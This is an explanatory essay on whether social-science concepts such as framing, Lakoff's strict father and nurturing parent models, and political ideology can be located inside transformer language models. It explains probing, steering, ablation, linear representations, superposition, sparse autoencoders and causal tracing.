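# Whether abstract social-science concepts can be located inside neural networks, and what that would mean for interpretability

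## What are frames and constructs, and what is there to look at inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of a text. Interpretability researchers study what the network computes between its input text and its output text. Much of their work has focused on things that are fairly easy to check, such as grammar or geography. More recently, some researchers have used the same methods to study social-science concepts, such as political ideology, moral values and the frames through which people judge public questions.

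In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) asked several models to write a short original story evoking the "strict father" frame, a view of authority as strong, disciplinary and morally in charge. They did not explain the frame in the request. Meta's Llama-2 wrote about a Mr. Johnson who stands in the doorway of his daughter's bedroom, scolds her for being almost an hour late for dinner and threatens to ground her for a month.

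Something in the network must be different when it produces this story than when it produces one about a gentle parent. It is an open question whether researchers can trace that difference to a part of the network, or a pattern in its numbers, that they can measure and change and that corresponds to the frame as social scientists define it. Asghari and Nenno went on to look for such a part or pattern in a later model, Llama-3. Whether anyone could find one depends a good deal on what a frame is, and social scientists have used the word to mean several things.

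### Frames in sociology, linguistics and communication research

The sociologist Erving Goffman made the word "frame" famous with his book *Frame Analysis* (1974). A Swedish essay on the book, Persson's *Frame Analysis* (2023), opens with Goffman's remark that the title phrase is a "slogan" for examining the organisation of experience. Suppose two people are rolling on the ground and hitting each other. A passer-by may take this for a fight or a rehearsal, and will decide whether to call the police accordingly. Frames in Goffman's sense are the "schemata of interpretation" (quoted in *Methods of Analysis*, 2019) that people use to identify and label what is in front of them. Goffman took the idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, for whom a frame was a message about how to take other messages. Goffman also conceded that only some frameworks form a neat system and that most have no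 articulated shape, so they may be hard to find in a table of numbers.

The linguist Charles Fillmore used the word more narrowly. *Frame Semantics* (1982) defines a frame as a system of concepts so connected that understanding any one of them requires understanding the whole system. The standard example is the verb *buy*, which a person can understand only by knowing about a buyer, a seller, goods and money. Mentioning one of these makes the other three available. Petruck's handbook article, also titled *Frame Semantics* (1996), compares the verbs that belong to this scene. *Buy* puts the buyer and the goods in the foreground and leaves the seller and the money in the background, *sell* foregrounds the seller and the goods, and *pay* leaves only the goods in the background. Nouns also depend on frames. *Building a Large Lexical Databank Which Provides Deep Semantics* (Fillmore, Wooters and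 Baker, 2001) explains that understanding *widow* requires knowing a whole history of marriage, death and social status.

Petruck also distinguishes evoking a frame from invoking one. Words evoke a frame when convention ties them to it, while readers invoke a frame when they bring it to a text that never names it. For example, most readers who are told that Julia will open her presents after blowing out the candles assume a birthday party, although no word in the sentence means birthday. A keyword search for frames would miss the birthday party frame here.

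FrameNet, a database that grew out of Fillmore's work, defines more than 1,000 linguistic frames. Asghari and Nenno place these near the less abstract end of a scale. A frame like the one behind *buy* is close to a complicated pattern of words that occur together, which language models learn well. The frames of political argument seem to need further levels of abstraction. When a defendant calls a trial a "witch hunt" and the prosecution speaks of the "rule of law", they describe the same courtroom but disagree about how to judge it.

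Communication researchers usually have that last case in mind. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) complained that the idea was everywhere in the social sciences but that nobody had written down a general theory of it. Entman's definition, now a standard one, is that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war did all four. It picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. Not every framed text does all four, and Entman allowed that many sentences in a text may do none of them. Leaving something out of a frame can matter as much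 as including it.

Entman illustrated the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 72 percent chose it, but when it was described as 400 people dying, 22 percent did. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, call this equivalency framing, because the two wordings are logically the same. They contrast it with emphasis framing, in which a text stresses one consideration over another, such as the danger of smoking to the smoker or to the smoker's family. Some scholars would restrict the study of frames to equivalency framing, and there is no settled agreement on how to measure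 either kind.

Entman also wrote that frames have at least four locations: the communicator, whose beliefs they organise; the text, where they show in keywords, stock phrases and omissions; the receiver; and the culture, which is the stock of frames that a group commonly uses. A language model fits awkwardly into this list because it takes in text like a receiver, produces text like a communicator, and learns from data that come from a culture. If researchers find a frame among the model's internal numbers, it is probably closest to the mental schema of a communicator or receiver, but people can label only the text as strict or nurturing.

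### The strict father and the nurturing parent

Asghari and Nenno took their two family frames from George Lakoff, another linguist, whose work builds on Fillmore's. An obituary, Common Dreams' *Charles J. Fillmore* (2014), traces the whole current political sense of "framing" to Fillmore's research. In *Metaphor, Morality, and Politics*, Lakoff (1995) wanted to explain why political positions cluster as they do, such as why the same Americans would oppose abortion and favour the death penalty, or want lower public spending and more prisons.

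Lakoff starts from the claim that people reason about morality largely through about two dozen metaphors. They speak of moral debts, as if good deeds were money, and of moral backbone, as if goodness were physical strength. He argues that conservatives and liberals share these metaphors but rank them differently, and that each side's ranking comes from its picture of the ideal family.

In the strict father model, the world is dangerous, and evil exists outside people and within them. The father protects the household, sets the rules, commands obedience and punishes disobedience. Children learn self-discipline this way, become self-reliant, and are on their own once grown. In the nurturant parent model, which Asghari and Nenno call "nurturing parent", children develop through empathy, care and secure attachment, and obey out of love and respect for their parents rather than fear of punishment.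 They also learn self-discipline, so that they can care for themselves and others.

A further metaphor carries all this into politics. People think of the nation as a family, with the government as parent and the citizens as children, so a view of how parents should behave becomes a view of how governments should. Lakoff derives these positions, among others:

| Issue | From the strict father model | From the nurturing parent model |
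|---|---|---|
| Social programmes | Oppose them: aid works against self-discipline and self-reliance | Support them: a parent provides for basic needs |
| Taxes | Cut them for the rich, who are model citizens | Ask more of the better-off, as older children help younger ones |
| Regulation of business | Oppose it: successful corporations are model citizens too | Support it: a parent protects children from pollution and unsafe products |
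| Crime | Favour retribution, including the death penalty | Prefer restitution, and defend the rights even of criminals |
| Abortion | Oppose it: it conflicts with the model's sexual self-control and its place for women | Give access to it: the women concerned need help or want control of their lives |

Lakoff qualifies the scheme by saying that moderates on both sides put self-interest first, that a person can be a strict father at home and a nurturing parent in politics, or the reverse, and that women can follow the strict father model. He also clearly sympathises with liberals, advising them on how to argue better and calling the strict father model "just plain wrong" about raising children. Conservative readers may not think he describes them accurately. The main argument for the scheme is that it explains the clustering of political positions better than the rival explanations he considers.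 That is a reasonable kind of argument, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

Two details of the theory make the frames hard to look for. First, both family models contain strength, self-interest and nurturance. Strict father morality ranks strength first and nurturance last, and the other model reverses the order. A difference in ranking is subtler than the presence or absence of a topic such as taxes. Second, the theory is about politics, but the story of Mr. Johnson has a literal strict father and no politics. A network could produce that story from what its training texts contain about angry fathers, even if nothing in the network links fathers to welfare or prisons.

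### Constructs and measures

A frame is what social scientists call a construct, a concept that a theory defines and that researchers measure through observable indicators because they can't observe it directly. Ideology is another construct. Political scientists measure the ideology of members of the United States Congress using roll-call votes, the recorded yes-or-no votes of each member. They fit a scale that places members who vote alike close together. The best-known scores of this kind, DW-NOMINATE, come from work by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal and run from about −1 on the left to 1 on the right on their main scale.

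The scores are a measure of ideology, which is the construct, and they can be inaccurate. In November 2021, six Democrats from the left of their party voted with most Republicans against the party's infrastructure bill. They objected that Democratic leaders had separated the bill from a larger package of social spending. A method that uses only votes treats this as evidence that the six are further to the right. Party discipline causes a different error, because members who disagree in private may vote the same way for years.

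Kunjar and colleagues cite a textbook criterion for a valid measure, that it represents "the intended, and only the intended, concept". The word "only" makes this hard to satisfy. Counting the words *father* and *punish* would pick up many texts that use Lakoff's strict father frame, but also court reports that have nothing to do with it.

Researchers who look for a construct inside a model also face this problem, because they need labelled examples and the labels come from a measure, such as vote scores for ideology or human annotators' judgements for frames. If they find a pattern in a network that predicts DW-NOMINATE scores, they need a further argument to call that pattern ideology.

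### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in these studies are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Meta's Llama-3-8B, the version of Llama-3 with about eight billion adjustable numbers, is convenient to study because researchers can download it and record everything it computes.

The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of about 128,000. Each token in the list has its own row of 4,096 numbers, which is the starting point for the computation. The row then passes through 32 layers, each of which adds a value to every number in it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The row for one token at one layer is an activation, and a single number in it is a coordinate.

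Inside each layer the addition happens in two steps. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$a_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \text{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t}), \qquad h_{\ell,t} = a_{\ell,t} + \text{FeedForward}_\ell(a_{\ell,t}).$$

The attention step moves information between tokens. Llama-3-8B has 32 attention heads in each layer that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds information from them according to those weights. In the story about Mr. Johnson, a head could carry information from the name to a later "he". Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so the activation at the last token of a request is the first that can include information from the whole request.

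The feed-forward step, also called a feed-forward layer, handles each token separately. It turns the 4,096 numbers into 14,336 intermediate values, which researchers call neurons, and then reduces them to 4,096 again. Asghari and Nenno cite earlier experiments that located much of a model's stored knowledge in these steps. After the last layer, the program converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in the list, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

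A 100-token story produces 32 × 4,096 × 100 numbers in the residual stream, or about 13 million, not counting the heads and neurons. If the network has a frame, it is some regularity in those numbers.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the individual parts of a language model mostly do not have single jobs. One neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and attention heads also have mixed functions. Many researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates along which an activation can score high or low, much as a combination of many survey answers can place a person on a scale when no single answer would. Asghari and Nenno, unusually, searched for single coordinates.

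### Probing, steering and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a label from activations. For a yes-or-no label the usual form is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each coordinate, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe scores the activation along the direction $w$ and turns the score into a probability that the text carries the label, for example "strict father".

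Steering changes the activation while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Researchers add a chosen amount $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ to the activation and observe how the output changes.

Ablation takes something away. For a direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1 the formula is

$$h' = h - (\hat{v}^\top h)\,\hat{v}.$$

To ablate a direction, researchers remove the part of the activation that lies along it and observe what the model no longer does. They can also ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or its average output.

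An example with two coordinates instead of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. If the activation is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A probe with this direction as its weights and a constant of −1 gives σ(2 − 1), a probability of about 73 percent. Steering with α = 3 moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the score to 5. Ablation moves the original activation to (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the score to 0.

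A probe does not change the model. Its success shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but the model may never use that information. Even showing that the information is present requires controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that, in badly designed early experiments, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from trained networks' representations. Steering and ablation intervene in the computation, so they can provide evidence about causes.

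### What "mechanistic interpretability" means

Asghari and Nenno's title puts their work under mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues say this field aims to understand the mechanisms behind a network's decisions well enough to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. The researcher Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. A 2021 definition compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

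People now apply the label "mechanistic" more loosely than that comparison suggests. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses. The strictest covers only research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network. Their example is a pair of attention heads that together help a model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and passing on what came after it. A broader technical use covers any description of a model's internals. The other two uses are social. One refers to the work of a particular research community with roots in AI safety, and the other to interpretability research on AI in general. A probe that predicts frame labels from activations is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the strict one, because it establishes only a correlation. An ablation that made the model portray Mr. Johnson as a gentler father would come closer to the strict sense.

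Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart first and then try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with concepts the network might use and look for parts that correspond to them. The search for the strict father is concept-based. Lakoff supplied the concept in 1995, based on his observations of American politics. A researcher who looks for it in Llama-3 can find a better or worse match, whatever else the network may have learned about fathers and governments.

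## What would it mean for a concept to have a location in a network?

A claim that the strict father frame is "in" Llama-3 can mean several things. One number in the activations might track the frame, a combination of thousands of numbers might track it, or the frame might be part of the computation that produces those numbers. Researchers have tested versions of all these ideas on other concepts, and the table applies eight of these versions to the frame.

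| Where the frame would be | What this predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron or coordinate | A single number separates strict father texts from others, and changing it alone changes the frame of the output | Each number separates them only slightly, though many together do it well |
| One direction | A weighted sum of coordinates separates the texts, and moving activations along it makes the output more or less strict | No weighted sum separates new texts, while a more flexible classifier does |
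| A subspace or curved surface | The frame needs two or more directions at once, and activations form a shape in them, such as a circle | One direction predicts and steers as well as several |
| A set of sparse autoencoder features, which are entries in a learned dictionary of directions | A few entries are active on strict father texts, and removing them removes the frame | The frame survives their removal, or a retrained dictionary lacks them |
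| Particular attention heads or feed-forward layers | Disabling a few components removes the frame and leaves other abilities intact | The damage is general, or other components take over |
| A layer and token position | Restoring the activation at one place restores the frame after damage to the input | Many places work equally well, or none does |
| A small set of weights | Changing those weights removes the frame and little else | Unrelated abilities suffer as much |
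| No location | Every part contributes a little, and no small part is enough | A small part turns out to control the frame and little else |

Some of these can be true together. An attention head in layer 10 could write a direction into the residual stream, the direction could stay readable up to layer 20, and a few thousand of the head's weights could do most of the computation that produces it. Others conflict, since information about the frame can't be both held almost entirely in one coordinate and spread evenly across all 4,096.

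### Local and distributed representations

The table's first and last rows correspond to the two sides of an old dispute about brains and artificial networks. In a localist representation, each concept has its own unit. The usual caricature is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when a person sees or thinks of a particular grandmother. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many concepts.

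Distributed representations can encode more concepts with the same number of units. Ten units that are either on or off can represent ten concepts in a localist scheme, where each concept has its own unit, but they can form 1,024 patterns. Similar concepts can also share units, so what a network learns about strict fathers carries over to strict headmasters. Defenders of localist representations can answer that separate units keep concepts distinct. When two distributed patterns are active at once, they add up, and the sum may look like a third pattern.

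*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces the distributed view in neural networks to two 1986 publications by Geoffrey Hinton, one of them with colleagues. Hinton trained a network on the relationships in two family trees. The network represented each person as a pattern over several units, but single units came to encode features such as the person's generation. So a concept can be spread over several units even when single units encode its features. The strict father frame could be represented similarly, with separate units for discipline, authority and danger but none for the whole frame.

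Whether a concept is local or distributed also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a concept lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a space with two coordinates. Both coordinates carry part of it, so it is distributed. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along that direction, the first coordinate carries all of it and the concept is local. Only the description of the activations has changed. Whether one coordinate carries the whole concept is therefore an interesting question only if the network's own axes are special in some way.

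### Why a single coordinate should not be special

In the residual stream, they should not be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, give the argument. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it through another matrix. Let $R$ be any rotation of the 4,096 axes. Because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing,

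$$W h = (W R^\top)(R h).$$

An engineer could rotate the whole stream by building the rotation into every matrix that writes to it and the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. The network's outputs would be exactly the same, but each coordinate would now be a mixture of the old ones. If coordinate 1,200 had tracked the strict father frame, probably no single coordinate would track it afterwards.

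Elhage and colleagues tried this on a model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all coordinates alike. Random rotations changed its prediction error by much less than retraining it from a different random start would. Interpretability researchers describe this as the residual stream having no privileged basis. The neurons inside a feed-forward layer do have one, because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and rotating the axes first would change the result. It therefore makes more sense to ask what one of those neurons responds to than what a coordinate of the stream responds to.

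Trained models depart from the theory in one known way. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large models take extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other. In the 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values in a typical layer. The values in an activation had far heavier tails than a bell curve. A random rotation removed those tails, as expected, so something in training had favoured the original axes.

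The researchers mainly suspect that the extreme values come from Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, which scales the adjustment of each weight separately and so treats the axes as special. They did not prove this, but they ruled out the normalisation step, since the extreme values remained after they changed it, and found strong evidence against rounding errors. The effect is also unnecessary, because models they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well and had no such outliers in the residual stream. A coordinate can be huge without tracking any concept a social scientist would recognise, so the outliers give little reason to expect a strict father coordinate.

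Some arithmetic shows how much the choice between coordinates and directions can matter. Take two equally large groups of texts whose activations differ on average by 2 standard deviations along one direction, with independent noise of the same size in every coordinate. The best rule puts a cut-off halfway between the two averages, 1 standard deviation from each. If the direction happens to be a single coordinate, that coordinate sorts

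$$\Phi(1) \approx 84\%$$

of the texts correctly, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its mean.

Now spread the same difference evenly over 4,096 coordinates. Each gets $2/\sqrt{4096} = 2/64$ of a standard deviation, so the cut-off is only 1/64 from each average, and a single coordinate sorts

$$\Phi(1/64) \approx 50.6\%$$

of the texts correctly, hardly better than a coin. The information is still there. If a researcher gives every coordinate a weight of 1/64 and adds them up, the small shifts combine to 4,096 × 1/64 × 1/64 = 1 standard deviation on each side of the cut-off, while the noise in the sum also has a standard deviation of 1. The full direction again sorts 84 percent.

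A search through single coordinates can also make a coordinate seem more informative than it is. With 100 texts, chance moves a coordinate's score up or down by about 5 points. Among 4,096 coordinates that each sort 50.6 percent of texts correctly in the long run, the highest-scoring one will sort about 68 of the 100 correctly. That could look like a discovery, but the coordinate's expected accuracy on new texts would still be 50.6 percent.

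### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A direction separates the texts as well after a rotation as before, because it turns along with everything else. This is one reason researchers usually look for directions. Another is a pattern they noticed in 2013 in the lists of numbers that early language models used for words. Subtracting the list for *queen* from the list for *king* gave roughly the same result as subtracting *woman* from *man*, as if one direction stood for gender.

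The pattern was less general than it first appeared. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word representations scored 75 percent on analogy tests of this kind, but below 30 percent on a larger test with more types of relation.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to concepts in general and to the activations inside a network. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. In the strong version of the hypothesis, a network represents all its concepts as directions, so a single counterexample refutes the hypothesis. In the weak version, a network represents some of its concepts that way. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute the weak version, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the concept was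 not one of the "some".

They propose to test one concept at a time. Researchers should first fix a model, a place in it, a collection of texts $D$ and a way of labelling them. The concept has a linear representation there if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, $y(x)$ is its label and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error the researchers will accept. For the strict father, the claim might be that a linear probe on layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, at the last token, mislabels at most 10 percent of a given set of newspaper editorials. That claim can fail. It also says nothing about sermons, or about Llama-2.

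The formula covers only what Lee and colleagues call formation, which is as much as a probe can show. For the separate claim of use, researchers need an intervention such as steering or ablation, and its effect should be selective. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this condition in a definition taken from Kiho Park and colleagues:

$$\Pr(z \mid \ell + \alpha \bar{\ell}_m) = \Pr(z \mid \ell).$$

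Here $\ell$ is the network's representation of the text so far, $\bar{\ell}_m$ is the direction for one attribute, and $z$ is an unrelated attribute. Adding any amount of the direction must not change the probability of $z$. For example, adding a "strict father" direction should make Mr. Johnson sterner without also moving the story to the 1950s.

Results depend heavily on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The network did represent the board linearly, but the researchers' first labels did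 not match that representation. Lakoff's categories could likewise differ from the ones a network uses. For example, a network might separate texts by whether the speaker approves of punishment, and only roughly by which model of the family the texts express.

Frequency seems to matter as well. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a linear formula links countries to their capitals in two models but fails for companies and their chief executives. Pairs that often occur together in the training data tended to have the linear form. This is a correlation, and nobody yet knows why some concepts become linear and others do not. If frequency is the reason, a common political contrast such as liberal against conservative is more likely to be linear than a frame that texts seldom name. Researchers have already reported directions for that contrast.

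*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. In the rotation argument, for example, if we treat a network and its rotated copy as equivalent, we can assign meaning to a direction but not to a single coordinate.

*The Frame Representation Hypothesis* uses "frame" in the linear-algebra sense of an ordered sequence of vectors, not in Goffman's or Lakoff's sense. It represents a word that a model splits into several tokens as a frame with one vector for each token, and a concept as the average of the frames of the words that share it. The method can steer a model's text towards a chosen concept, but it has no particular connection with political framing.

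### Circles, spirals and subspaces

Some concepts do not fit on a line. If a network placed the seven days of the week along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On a circle the problem disappears. Day $k$ gets the position

$$\left(\cos \frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin \frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

which takes two directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in Llama-3-8B and concentric layers for token position in an older kind of network. These cases refute the strong version of the linear hypothesis.

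A linear probe can still succeed when a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle. The seven points are the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other six. A probe for "Monday" would therefore work, but researchers could not infer the circle from its accuracy. To find the shape, they have to compare the positions of all seven days.

An ideology or a frame could have several dimensions without being circular. Lakoff's two family models rank the same values differently, so a network might need one direction for strength and another for nurturance, with the frame depending on the balance between them. A single direction fitted to strict and nurturing texts would then separate typical cases but do badly on a text about a father who is both stern and tender. To test this, researchers would need to collect texts that vary the two values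 separately and check whether two directions predict the labels of new texts better than one.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network that represents concepts as directions could store far more concepts than it has coordinates, with some interference between them, if the directions do not have to be exactly perpendicular. A space with 4,096 coordinates has room for only 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Researchers call storing more concepts than coordinates in this way superposition.

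Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks. They made artificial data with, for instance, 20 features, squeezed each example $x$ into 5 numbers, and trained the network to recover the original:

$$h = W x, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the five most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. It did this only when it included a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

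The simplest arrangement stores two features in opposite directions on one axis, as $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is active, $h$ is positive and ReLU($h$) recovers it; if only the second is active, ReLU($-h$) recovers it. The method fails when both are active, because they cancel, but this seldom happens if the features are rare. Someone inspecting $h$ alone would see a number that responds to two unrelated things, as many neurons in language models seem to.

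The evidence for superposition in large models is indirect. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several unrelated functions can also arise when a network has enough room for every feature. A popular argument for separate concept directions relies on reports that the directions for unrelated concepts are perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it seemed, because random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

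A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of values $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in the original activation space, and each value in $z$ gives the amount of that direction in the mixture. With an expansion factor of 8, an autoencoder for Llama-3-8B's residual stream would have a dictionary of 32,768 directions. Training minimises

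$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises using many directions at once. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the largest values in $z$, commonly between 32 and 150. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its activation, the model began writing about the bridge.

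Autoencoders suit exploration because nobody has to supply labels. For a concept that researchers have already chosen, Barez and colleagues suggest that probes and other methods with labels may be more reliable, and the known failures of autoencoders support that suggestion. In a badly tuned dictionary, 10 to 50 percent of the entries are never or almost never active. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several. General features can also have gaps. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on *short* because a special feature for *short* activates instead. A strict father feature could likewise fail to activate on courtroom speeches if the dictionary had a separate entry for those. And when researchers retrain a dictionary on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features reappear.

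Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that good reconstruction cannot settle which dictionary is right, because other sets of sparse directions may rebuild the activations equally well. A label that predicts when a feature will be active doesn't settle it either, because such labels can score highly even on random structure. To show that a set of features is the location of the frame, a researcher would need the checks that Barez and colleagues recommend: removing the features should remove the frame, activating them should produce it, and neither change should affect anything else.

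### Components, layers and tokens

Directions describe how a network represents information. Researchers can also ask which components produce that representation. The standard example of a function performed by particular components is the pair of attention heads that continues "ABABA" with "B".

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022, is the main method for finding where a fact enters the computation. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The researcher runs the sentence normally and saves every activation, then runs it again with the words "Eiffel Tower" corrupted, for example by adding random noise to the numbers that represent them. The model no longer answers "Paris". The researcher then repeats the corrupted run many times, restoring one saved activation at one layer and token each time. If restoring an activation brings "Paris"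 back, that activation carried information the answer depended on.

The method needs a clear output to restore, and a frame doesn't provide one. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing circuits, which are networks of cooperating components, explain the choice of a single token. Explaining behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult. Mr. Johnson becomes a strict father over a whole story, through a posture in a doorway, a scolding and a threat. Tracing the word "grounded" would explain only one sign of the frame.

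When researchers knock out a head that normally performs a task, other components may make up for it, so the head looks unimportant. Researchers may also identify one path to an output and miss others that contribute to it. Even when a location is well supported, changing the component there may not reliably change the behaviour.

Probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers of a network. In one study of concepts such as truthfulness, flattery and refusal, the 15th of 28 layers worked best. Lee and colleagues point out that this doesn't match the mathematical arguments for linear representations, which apply only to the last layer, and that nobody has fully explained why the middle layers do better.

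A layer also gives only an approximate location. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and nothing automatically erases what earlier layers added, so a direction that appears in layer 12 may still be there in layer 20. A peak at layer 15 can mean that the information is complete by then, that it has not yet mixed with information used to predict the next word, or both.

### A small set of weights

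A network's activations change with every text, but its weights stay the same after training, so a concept with a permanent location would have to be in the weights. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for such a location for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Psychologists test this ability with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is inside.

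The researchers used the squared gradient of the model's error to estimate how sensitive its performance on such stories was to each weight. They selected the most sensitive weights in each matrix, excluding any that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary text, and replaced them with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. They tried selections of up to 0.005 percent of the weights and reported the one that did the most damage.

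In Llama-3-8B, the chosen weights made up at most 0.003 percent of the total, or about 200,000 weights. Overwriting them lowered the average score on eight kinds of story from 61.69 to 49.00 out of 100, and the score on false-belief stories about containers from 66 to 32. Overwriting the same number of random weights had almost no effect. Most of the other models lost between 6 and 23 points.

This shows how fragile a network can be, but the damage extended beyond theory of mind. The altered models also became worse at repeating a text word for word, and most of them did worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by about a fifth, from 6.14 to 7.46, though Wu and colleagues call such changes marginal. They also observe that performance fell more on moral scenarios and logical fallacies than on factual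 questions and school mathematics, which gives some support to a link with social reasoning.

Their own account of the mechanism suggests a more general effect. Attention heads select which tokens to attend to by comparing two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. Most current models rotate these lists by an angle that depends on the token's position, which gives the heads information about word order. The sensitive weights were concentrated where this position signal is strongest. The heads normally put spare attention on the first token, but overwriting these weights disrupted that pattern, and attention shifted to the wrong words. Such a model would have trouble with any task that requires close reading.

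The results for single story types fit this explanation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on false-belief stories about containers rose after the damage, from 87.5 to 96. Its average fell because it did worse on control stories, such as those in which the character opens the container and sees what is inside. That looks more like a failure to track details than a loss of the concept of false belief. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average barely changed, from 38.25 to 38.13. Jamba-1.5-Mini, which does not encode positions by rotation, improved slightly.

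Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, took a stronger view in Stevens News, the university's news service, after a journal published the work in August 2025. Zhang said the results suggest that models use built-in patterns for tracking positions to form internal "beliefs". The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that, in many models, theory-of-mind tasks depend on weights that much else depends on too. Disrupting those weights can impair an ability even if the ability is not located in them.

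Superposition makes it doubtful that concepts have weights of their own. If many features share the same coordinates, they also share the weights that connect them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition and consider it a central obstacle to describing a network's circuits in general rather than for one example at a time.

### No location at all

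A network might also write good strict father stories without having a strict father representation. It could have learned thousands of small regularities, for instance that stern fathers stand in doorways, that curfews lead to punishments, and that speeches about welfare cheats also praise hard work. Together these would produce consistent texts because the network's training texts were consistent. Some researchers suspect that many concepts emerge this way, from the interaction of a network's parts, without any explicit representation.

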